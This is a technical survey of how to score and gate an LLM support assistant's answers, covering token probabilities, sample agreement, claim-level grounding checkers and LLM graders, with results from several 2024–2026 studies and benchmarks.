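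Three of the four scores failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. When asked to state their confidence, models reused a few figures, most of them high, and in the instruction-tuned models these figures were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers, as expected, because it is the probability of a label and is affected by any polarisation in the model's probabilities. The third score, claim-conditioned probability, estimates at each token whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning, and multiplies the results. The product fell to almost zero for every long answer, because even 2,000 tokens at 0.99 each multiply to about two in a billion.

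The fourth score was the share of sampled responses that reached the same conclusion. It rose with accuracy and matched it well across models and datasets.

A likely reason is that a single response contains only one line of reasoning. If r stands for the reasoning a model might write and a for its final answer, the probability of the answer is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

The probability of the final token gives only $P(a\mid x,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose a model reasons its way to "30 days" in 70% of attempts and to "14 days" in the rest. In both cases the final figure follows from the reasoning, so its probability is near 1. Ten separate attempts will split roughly seven to three, which shows the uncertainty that the final token's probability misses. Müller and colleagues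 offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

The multiple-choice part of this test was easier than it may sound, because three of the four options are wrong and a model can make many confident, correct judgements by rejecting obviously bad ones. The finding is more convincing because agreement also tracked accuracy on the arithmetic questions, which had no listed options. Both kinds of question have definite answers that a program can compare, whereas it is harder to decide whether two customer-support replies agree.

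### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Comparing sampled answers doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes every time, and post-training can worsen this problem by making the answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten short answers from the post-trained model Qwen3-14B for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. All ten answers formed one group on 40% of the questions when compared by wording, and on 79% when compared by meaning. On these questions semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

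The base version of the same model gave ten similar answers to only 1% of the questions in a 200-question subset, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. In another model family, the share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4% after DPO. A third family, whose developers used a different recipe, had a final share of 0.5%. Post-training doesn't necessarily produce this effect, and the size of the effect varies greatly.

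On the single-group questions, where all the samples agreed, token entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603. Over all 790 questions it scored 0.599, while semantic entropy scored 0.548 and used about eleven times as much compute. P(True) scored 0.427, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Token entropy ranked answers fairly well in half of the question categories, with an AUROC of 0.658, but in the other half it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.395.

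Müller and colleagues found agreement reliable, and much of the difference from these results comes from the questions. On a popular misconception, a model is likely to have learned one false answer and to repeat it. In a long calculation, a mistake can happen at many points, so separate attempts tend to go wrong in different ways. Agreement also depends on answer length. In a check on 50 questions, the share with ten similar answers fell from 32% to 8% when the length limit rose from 40 tokens to 200, although longer texts also share less wording simply because they are longer.

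*The Alignment Tax* is also the weaker study. Its sole author, an independent researcher, used compressed models and a 3-billion-parameter model to label answers as right or wrong. In a check, those labels matched the reference answers only 77% of the time, and labelling errors usually pull an AUROC towards 0.5. The counts of similar answers don't depend on the labels, so they are more trustworthy than the AUROCs.

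Token entropy did better on grade-school mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.724. Keeping the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But longer solutions were more often wrong, and response length predicted errors better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.849. Keeping the shortest half raised accuracy to 96%. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. Anyone who tests an elaborate confidence score should compare it with a simple baseline such as response length.

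### Confidently wrong answers and strict error limits

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how consistent mistakes affect a gate. They used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (open-ended versions of medical exam questions). They tested mean log-probability, semantic entropy and a probe that gave its score before the model wrote anything.

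The AUROCs on TriviaQA varied widely from model to model:

| Model | Mean log-probability | Semantic entropy | Probe | Entropy and probe combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Mean log-probability was useless for telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it worked fairly well for Ministral. Ministral is made by Mistral, whose instruction-tuned models did not show polarisation in the larger study. For every model, semantic entropy ranked short factual answers better than mean log-probability did. The gap was smaller on the biomedical questions, where semantic entropy averaged 0.76 and mean log-probability averaged 0.66.

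Despite an AUROC of 0.84, a large group of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of them were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call such answers confidently wrong. A threshold can't separate answers that share a score, so it can't lower the error rate within this group. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 36 of those are wrong. The strictest gate that releases any answers releases all 300, with 12% errors. An operator who wants 5% can't get there with a stricter threshold, however well entropy ranks the other 700. On BioASQ, entropy-based gates for Ministral could not get the error rate below 15% without rejecting almost everything.

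To measure this problem, the researchers defined the target calibration error (TCE). For each target error rate $\alpha$, they choose the loosest threshold that keeps errors at or below $\alpha$ on a calibration set. They apply that threshold to new questions and record the actual error rate among released answers, $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$. The TCE is the average gap over targets from 5% to 30%:

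$$\text{TCE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\bigr].$$

If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% lead to actual error rates of 12%, 13% and 16%, the gaps are 7, 3 and 1 points, and the TCE is 0.037. TCE also rises when a gate makes fewer errors than allowed, and it assigns the model's overall error rate to a gate that releases no answers. A high TCE on MedicalQA, where the models were right on only 17% to 23% of questions, can therefore mean that the gate released nothing.

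The probe can help because it gives different scores to answers that all have zero entropy. Phillips and colleagues combined it with each entropy-based score through a simple regression and report that this generally improved both error control and the trade-off between risk and coverage. In their detailed results, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the TCE in five of the twelve pairings of model and question set and raised it in seven. On TriviaQA, for example, it cut Gemma's TCE from 0.215 to 0.057 but raised Qwen's from 0.045 to 0.077. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

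The probe was more useful with mean log-probability, lowering the TCE in eight of the twelve pairings. On TriviaQA the average TCE fell from 0.189 to 0.062, slightly better than the 0.084 for semantic entropy alone. This combination needs no extra samples, so it uses much less compute at run time.

A probe needs access to the model's activations and labelled answers, 700 per question set in this study. It may also fail on types of question it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor on trivia alone. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, but 0.62 on grade-school mathematics and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage.

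### From open models to frontier models

The 2026 studies described here all used open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The three that tested short answers used models with 14 billion or fewer. Size alone is a poor guide to how a stronger model would behave. Calibration improved with size in the 2022 tests, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that size had little effect in base models, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In *The Alignment Tax*, the AUROC of token entropy on TruthfulQA was 0.54 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.49 for the 14-billion one.

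Training seems to matter more than size, so it is risky to assume that old results on label probabilities still hold. Frontier models have gone through far more reinforcement learning than the RLHF model whose label probabilities were corrected with a temperature of 2.5. Outsiders also have few ways to check, because the strongest closed models no longer return log-probabilities. Agreement between samples can be measured without log-probabilities, and it can reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides, whatever the model's size. But at any size, it misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but it can still repeat those it makes.

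The evidence for token scores is strongest when the answer is a fixed label or a short fact and the model's probabilities have not polarised. It gives little reason to trust them on long reasoning, or on questions where a false belief is widespread. A developer can test a particular model with a few hundred labelled answers, which are enough for a histogram of the scores and a rough AUROC. The AUROC should use full-precision log-probabilities so that rounding doesn't create ties. For sampling methods, *The Alignment Tax* suggests drawing ten answers to each question and counting how often all ten agree, which requires no labels. It advises against relying on sampling if this happens on more than 5% of questions. That limit is too strict as a general rule, because a model that reliably answers correctly will also give unanimous answers. The more important figure is the number of unanimous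 answers that are wrong, and measuring it requires labels.

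## How does a second model check an answer against its sources?

A grounding check can catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, such as a 30-day limit learned from other shops, because it compares the answer with the retailer's own documents. It needs only the text of the answer, so it also works with closed models that return no log-probabilities.

### From an answer to one score

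The system retrieves relevant passages, usually the same ones the answering model used, and then splits the answer into claims. A checker, which is a grader for this one task, compares each claim with each passage and scores how likely the passage is to support the claim. A program combines these scores into one number, and the gate compares that number with its threshold.

Suppose the support assistant drafts a reply that says the customer can return the kettle within 30 days, needs the receipt, and will get the delivery charge back. The returns policy does not cover delivery charges. The checker scores the three claims 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08. Their mean, 0.67, is above a threshold of 0.5, but the lowest score is below it.

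The lowest claim score is usually the safer choice for a gate, because one invented promise is enough to cause trouble. However, using it makes the gate stricter on longer answers. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, the gate will block about 40% of ten-claim answers in which every claim is supported.

When there are several passages, a claim usually needs support from only one of them. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, therefore counts a sentence as supported if any document supports it. One of the scores that Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested also takes the lowest result across the sentences. If $M(D_i,c_j)$ is the checker's score for claim j against passage i, the whole answer scores

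$$s=\min_j\,\max_i\,M(D_i,c_j).$$

Checking a claim against each passage separately and keeping the best score can give the wrong result. A claim that combines facts from two pages may fail against each one, although a developer can avoid this by giving the checker both pages at once. If the search finds both last year's and this year's returns policies, a claim supported only by the old one will still pass.

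It is less clear how finely to split an answer. One sentence can hold several facts. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence containing four facts states that airlines blame weather and labour problems and that experts disagree. The claim that experts reject the weather explanation is unsupported, because the expert in the source accepted it. But checking every fact separately takes many calls. Biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts each, so checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 calls per biography.

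The extra calls helped little in that paper's tests. Splitting sentences into facts raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% and changed the scores of specialised checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, while costs rose two- to fourfold. There is better evidence for splitting a longer text into sentences. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that checks news summaries sentence by sentence. It correctly judged 15 summaries that one of its component models got wrong when reading them whole. In eight of those cases, checking each sentence separately had isolated a single wrong detail.

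### Textual entailment

These checks are based on textual entailment. A text entails a claim if a reader who believed the text would conclude that the claim is true. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between documents that support a claim, contradict it or do not contain it. For example, a policy that allows 30 days supports "you have 30 days", contradicts "you have 60 days" and does not contain "we refund delivery charges".

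Most checkers merge the last two relations into one label, "unsupported". A true statement therefore fails the check if the documents don't contain it. This test is stricter than asking whether the answer is correct, and it suits a retailer that wants its assistant to promise only what is in its policy.

### Why a small model can do this

A checker compares an answer with source text it is given, so it needs much less stored knowledge than a model that answers from facts it learned in training. The best model in *MiniCheck* had 770 million parameters and scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

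Its training data had to be harder than ordinary entailment examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only in combination, such as "small appliances can be returned within 30 days, even if used" and "kettles count as small appliances". It then wrote one document containing all of these sentences and another with one missing. The two documents look almost the same, but only the first supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check every fact and combine information across sentences. A later version with 7 billion parameters beat much larger models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this to how the model's makers selected and prepared its training data.

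The advantage shrinks when the checker has to work something out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with GPT-6 as a grader. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, at 0.36% of the price. It fell behind on mathematics, code and logic.

Small checkers struggle with arithmetic. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into documents and claims, half of them false. Its 1-billion-parameter checker judged 52.2% of the claims correctly, barely better than guessing, and 61.0% after extra training on such problems. A support assistant that works out partial refunds needs a calculator for that step, even if its checker scores well on ordinary prose.

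A checker may do better if it writes a short reason before its verdict. Doing so raised the score of Bergeron and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter checker from 67.6% to 75.7%, and that of Rao and colleagues' checker from 57.5% to 78.1%. The second gain probably overstates the benefit, since the smaller MiniCheck model writes no reasons and still reached 74.7%. In a gate, a written reason can also direct a human reviewer to the passage in dispute.

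### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The percentages above, apart from those for arithmetic, come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the *MiniCheck* paper introduced. It now combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document, and its test set has 29,320 claims. The percentages are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50%, however rare unsupported claims are. The overall score is the mean of the scores on the 11 datasets, weighted equally.

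In 2025 results from Bergeron and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Those general models are now old, so the comparison no longer shows how a small checker performs against the best models available.

By November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the public leaderboard. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a decision model takes a text and a set of questions with fixed answer types, such as yes/no or a choice among named options, and returns a probability for every question in parallel. Hobbs and Hinson list the best of these models, nimble-v4-max, at 79.5% and Jev at 78.7%. Their own system, which combines two decision models with a general frontier model, also scored 79.5%. They founded the company that sells this system, but they finalized it before the test and published its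 verdict on every claim.

These gaps are too small to be a good basis for choosing a checker. The 95% interval around Hobbs and Hinson's score runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which is wider than the gap between first and fifth place. The labels have also been public for years, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

Scores have risen by about two points since 2025, and part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark itself. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the leading systems in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Because models have improved so much elsewhere, disputed labels are a likely cause of this flat score, though nobody has shown that here.

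The closest comparison with a current frontier model is in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Astra was told to answer without showing any reasoning. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. (Both figures are lower than Jev's leaderboard score, which comes from different claims.) Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. Jev passed more of the unsupported claims than Astra did (23.2% against 14.1%), but their balanced accuracy was similar because Jev also passed more of the supported ones.

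### What a checker does to 1,000 answers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. That rate is realistic, since Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test in which the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported material to 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags 25% of the supported ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. It flags 305 answers, of which 80 are unsupported and 225 are supported. Of the 695 answers it releases, 20 (2.9%) are unsupported.

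In general, if a share u of answers is unsupported, and the checker catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

$$\text{unsupported share of released answers}=\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c)+(1-u)(1-f)}.$$

The check has cut the share of unsupported answers from 10% to 2.9%, but about three quarters of the answers it sends to reviewers are supported. Checkers with similar overall scores differ a good deal in how they balance catching unsupported answers against flagging supported ones. The table shows results for the same 1,000 answers, using the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured.

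| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Flagged | Unsupported among flagged | Unsupported among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 77.5% | 305 | 80 | 20 (2.9%) |
| One decision model alone | 77.9% | 165 | 67 | 33 (4.0%) |
| Hobbs and Hinson's full system | 79.5% | 240 | 77 | 23 (3.0%) |

The first two have almost the same balanced accuracy. The decision model sends reviewers little more than half as many cases, but 13 more unsupported answers reach customers. Which is better depends on the cost of a reviewer's time and the cost of a false promise. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, whatever those costs are.

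Bergeron and colleagues publish the raw counts for their checker on RAGTruth, the benchmark dataset that most resembles a support assistant's work. It contains responses that language models wrote from supplied material, in which people marked the unsupported passages. The checker caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282. It passed 13,649 supported claims and wrongly flagged 1,396. So 59% of its flags were false alarms, and 2.0% of the claims it passed were unsupported, compared with 7.8% of all claims before the check.

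These figures are for single claims, but a customer receives a whole answer. If errors were independent, an answer whose five claims all passed would still contain at least one unsupported claim about 10% of the time. Testing claim by claim can therefore make a gate look much safer than it is for long answers.

### Similar wording and matching text

Some systems measure similarity instead of entailment. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects, and the program checks how close the answer's list is to the source's. This is fast and takes little compute, but it can miss a wrong detail, because "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" get nearly the same list.

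Sinha tested how much this matters by setting the threshold for each dataset to catch about 95% of unsupported answers, then counting how many supported answers the check flagged by mistake. With artificial errors, made by swapping in answers to other questions, it wrongly flagged no supported answers. With real language model errors, a combination of similarity and entailment scores wrongly flagged 50% of supported texts in one dataset, 88% in RAGTruth and 100% in HaluEval, a set of ChatGPT errors. Embedding similarity alone also wrongly flagged 100% on HaluEval, so both methods did slightly worse there than flagging 95% of texts at random.

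GPT-4o-mini, used as a grader on HaluEval, wrongly flagged 7% of correct answers. It caught 67% of errors, which was fewer than the similarity-based scores caught, but when those scores were set to catch the same share, they still wrongly flagged about 78% of correct answers. The text therefore contained information that helped distinguish errors from correct answers, and the similarity-based scores did not capture it.

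In Sinha's tests, a standard entailment model wrongly flagged every supported answer on HaluEval, and a combination of two wrongly flagged 57% of them. These were general-purpose models trained on older entailment data, a weakness that the *MiniCheck* training set was meant to fix. A developer should test any checker on the assistant's real errors, because a useless score can look perfect on swapped or invented ones.

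Another shortcut is to search the source for the values in the answer. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, built a check that looks for exact and approximate matches and tests whether totals add up. They chose its threshold on 15,090 RAGTruth training responses and applied it unchanged to 2,700 others. It flagged 84% of the responses with unsupported content but also roughly 64% of the sound ones, and only 41.5% of its flags were right. Withholding the lowest-scoring half of the responses raised accuracy from 65% for the full set to 76% for the rest.

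The AUROC for text matching was 0.64 overall. It was highest on text written from structured records, at 0.67, and close to chance on question answering, at 0.57. Two small commercial models used as graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.85 and 0.84 on the same responses. Averaging a grader's score with the text-matching score did slightly worse than using the grader alone. The researchers work for a company that sells such layered checks, so this result is more believable because it runs against their interest. But they did not fix a threshold for the graders, so the AUROCs measure how well the graders rank responses, not how well they would perform at a preset threshold.

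Simple rules can also make a better system worse. Hobbs and Hinson used a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

### A commercial check with an adjustable threshold

A gate can use a commercial checker such as TypeSafe's Jev. The developer sends Jev the claim, the evidence and a question with two permitted answers, "supported" and "not supported". Jev returns one of the answers and a probability for each. The program acts on the verdict only if its probability meets a threshold the developer has set. Otherwise, it passes the claim to a person or a stronger model.

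Do Rosario and Atef measured the effect of raising that threshold. In the table, a claim counts as decided if Jev's confidence in either answer reached the threshold.

| Claims decided | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Unsupported claims passed, among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

At the strictest setting the check is accurate, but it leaves almost two thirds of the claims undecided. A gate could release only some of the rest, because the check confidently rejects the others. The table also comes from only 495 claims, 40% of them unsupported. A retailer whose assistant makes fewer unsupported claims would find that a larger share of the "supported" verdicts were correct at every setting. Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim checking and buys from both model makers.

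The threshold can't be read as an accuracy figure, because Jev's probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Other checkers can give the operator less control than Jev does. Most of those tested in *MiniCheck* returned scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold had little effect. Even Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave 86 of the 495 claims exactly 0, so no threshold can separate those 86 from one another.

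Requiring a second checker to agree is another way to make the check stricter. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two decision models from different companies both rated a claim as supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. That accuracy would be lower on harder material, since 78% of all the claims in the test were supported.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that the supplied text supports the answer. If the retailer's returns policy page contains a typing error or is out of date, even a perfect checker will pass a wrong answer that matches it.

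For company rules, keeping the documents current is more reliable than asking a checker to spot bad sources from its own knowledge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested a method that tries to balance a model's knowledge against the evidence. With this method, GPT-4o-mini judged 67% of claims correctly when the evidence was correct and 55% when it was incorrect. A newer model would probably do better, but its knowledge could still conflict with the evidence. For example, a checker that distrusts unusual documents might reject a retailer's genuine 45-day policy because most shops allow 30.

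An answer can also be supported by its sources but fail to address the question. For the customer who bought a kettle from an outside seller, the draft reads "used appliances can be returned within 30 days with a receipt", which matches the policy for the retailer's own goods. A checker that sees only the policy and the draft should pass it. To catch the error, the checker needs a claim that includes the details of the question, such as "a used kettle from an outside seller can be returned within 30 days", which the policy does not support.

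Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone. In the tests reported in *MiniCheck*, it left scores unchanged or lowered them by up to 1.4 points, although *MiniCheck* still describes the step as necessary in general. The rewriting filled in missing details from the surrounding text, and the benchmark's labels cover only whether the document supports the claim, so a checker could earn no credit for noticing that an answer addressed the wrong case. A support assistant therefore has more to gain from the rewriting than the benchmark suggests.

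The search can also fail. Suppose the retailer has a separate page on outside sellers, but the search returns only the general policy, which offers 30 days on "all appliances sold on this site". The text the checker receives then fully supports the answer but lacks the passage that would overturn it. Răduță and colleagues note that when a search returns a plausible but wrong passage, the answering model and the grader may both accept the same false answer. Adding a second grader does not help if both graders receive the same passages. A separate, wider search for the check might find the missing page, but it requires more calls.

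A failed search can also cause false alarms by missing the passage that supports a correct answer. To find out which problem an assistant has, developers can have people label a sample of answers twice, once for support in the retrieved text and once for correctness. Answers that are supported but wrong suggest a problem with the documents, the search or the reading of the question, and changing the checker's threshold will not remove them.

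## When a model grades an answer, how far can the grade be trusted?

Many questions have no source document to check an answer against. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant whether vinegar will damage a stainless-steel kettle. No policy page covers this, so the assistant answers from what it learned in training, and any score for the answer also has to depend on a model's knowledge.

A developer can get that score in three ways. The assistant can state its confidence along with its answer, which adds only a few tokens. The developer can also make a second call that gives the same model the question and the finished answer and asks for a grade (P(True) is one version of this self-grading). Or the developer can send the second call to a different model. Only the third method uses a model with different training, which is more likely to catch errors the assistant learned in its own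 training.

A grade often comes as a verdict and a confidence level, such as "correct, 90%". The gate needs the chance that the answer is right, so the program should turn "incorrect, 90%" into a score of 0.1.

### The case for grading

Like grounding checks, all three methods need only text, so they work with closed models. Checking can also be easier than answering. Someone who can't solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. When Li and colleagues compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra, both picked the correct program from almost every pair in which the bug was visible in the text. On problems where the grader had to trace what the code does, Jev scored 21 points lower than Astra. Checking a plain fact, such as the claim about vinegar, is no easier than answering, because the grader has to know the same fact the assistant needed.

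The grader's strength relative to the assistant also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for mistakes in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three found errors more easily in the work of Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' work. A grader weaker than the assistant is therefore a poor choice for questions that require substantial reasoning.

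### Why stated scores bunch near the top

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 when answering questions about general knowledge, mathematics and popular misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

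Part of the cause seems to be that models favor certain numbers. A model writes its confidence token by token like any other text, so it is likely to choose a number that is common in the training text, whatever the question. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale. When the prompt allowed only 60 to 100, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range, and the models kept to round numbers even on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. The scores were still informative, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

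Because the scores bunch at a few values, a gate has few distinct thresholds to choose from. Answers with the same stated score pass or fail together, as answers with zero entropy do, so the strictest usable gate on Gemini's scores would release 68.4% of its answers, and 21% of those would be wrong. Lowering the threshold further raises coverage sharply at each common score and barely changes it in between.

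Small open-weight models are worse at grading their own answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 87% to 97% of stated confidences were at the top of the scale, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. Asking for one of ten named categories instead of a number did not fix this. The prompt disrupted the answers themselves, and most models' accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%.

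Better prompts do help larger models. Dai and Wang got modestly more informative scores from every model with a scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added a warning to the grading prompt that the model had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations". The prompt also included a new instruction to argue that the text was acceptable, then that it was not, before deciding. With both additions, calibration error fell for all ten models tested on 2,700 checks of text against sources. It fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models and rose by an average of 0.7 points for the five newer ones.

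Hsiao's results are a good reason to stop dismissing stated confidence based on tests of older models. The warning and the debate made the scores better calibrated and more spread out. The results are less useful for setting a strict gate, because none of the study's six measures is the error rate among the highest-scoring answers.

### How overconfident are graders?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released up to mid-2025 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and the model picks one. The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways: the figure it stated, the share of ten repeated votes that agreed and, for eight models, the normalised probability of the chosen label.

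| Grader | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The accuracy column is for the runs with stated confidence. Voting made calibration worse for nine of the 14 models, probably because a grader that misjudges a pair tends to misjudge it the same way each time. Six models scored below 50%, although guessing would get about half the pairs right, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some of their apparent overconfidence may come from how the study scored their replies.

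ECE averages over all scores, so Tian and colleagues proposed a measure limited to the verdicts a system would act on, those with a confidence within 10 points of 100 or of 0. If P is the percentage of verdicts in these two bands and a is their accuracy,

$$\text{TH-Score}=\bigl(e^{\,a-0.5}-1\bigr)\times P.$$

GPT-4.1 placed 38% of its verdicts in the low and top confidence bands, and 83% of those were right. Mistral-Nemo placed 89% of its verdicts in these bands, but only 20% of those were right, which makes its combined score negative. The score is flawed because it rewards high accuracy in the low band, where a well-calibrated grader would mostly be wrong. The published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, and two of the paper's tables assign the top score to different models. The accuracy and share of verdicts in the top band are more useful to an operator than the combined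 score.

The proposed remedy, LLM-as-a-Fuser, gives one model the verdicts, confidences and written reasons of several graders and asks it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. A majority vote of the graders reached 80.0%, with an ECE of 0.108. The benefit depended on which model was the fuser. Qwen3-235B departed from the majority 46 times and was right in 34, but GPT-4o departed from it 118 times and was wrong in 112, which lowered accuracy to 49.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a good grader alone, also got worse as a fuser. Every decision takes a call to each grader and another to the fuser, so the method suits a small number of high-stakes decisions better than a busy support line.

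### Graders that return only a probability

A decision model like Jev returns probabilities instead of writing text, so it avoids stated numbers. It can answer yes/no questions, choose among labels and rate a text on ordered levels. The drawback is that a reviewer who receives a blocked answer gets no explanation.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. TypeSafe has not published the recipe, but a penalty based on the Brier score would encourage calibration because, like the loss used in base training, it is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. It therefore does not push probabilities towards 1, as preference training can.

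Guo and colleagues tested how well calibrated Jev's probabilities are. They asked it whether the outputs of five small models showed a particular fault, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or making a claim the source did not support. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 across all 31 benchmarks pooled. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.168, whereas perfectly calibrated probabilities would have given about 0.074 with samples of that size.

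Both results can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a grader gives a score of 0.8 to 100 answers about deliveries and 100 about product care, and 95 of the delivery answers and 65 of the product care answers are right. Over all 200, 80% are right, so the score looks perfect, but a manager who trusts it and releases them all will send out 35 wrong answers about product care when the score implies 20. On a typical benchmark, Jev's average probability differed from the fault's real frequency by 12.5 points.

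Jev's ranking of decisions by confidence was much more reliable than the confidence scores themselves. The median AUROC was 0.886, and keeping only the more confident half of the decisions raised median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3%. A developer can therefore use Jev's score in a gate, provided they set the threshold using labelled answers to the same kind of question.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger grader

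Li and colleagues used that ranking to save money. Their system accepts Jev's verdict if the verdict's probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to GPT-6 to judge from scratch. Jev cost $0.044 per thousand judgments and took a median of 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. The AUROCs in the table are for each grader's confidence in its own verdicts.

| Task | Jev accuracy | GPT-6 accuracy | Jev AUROC | GPT-6 AUROC |
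|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| Checking short answers against evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Finding the correct answer (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% | 0.745 | 0.907 |

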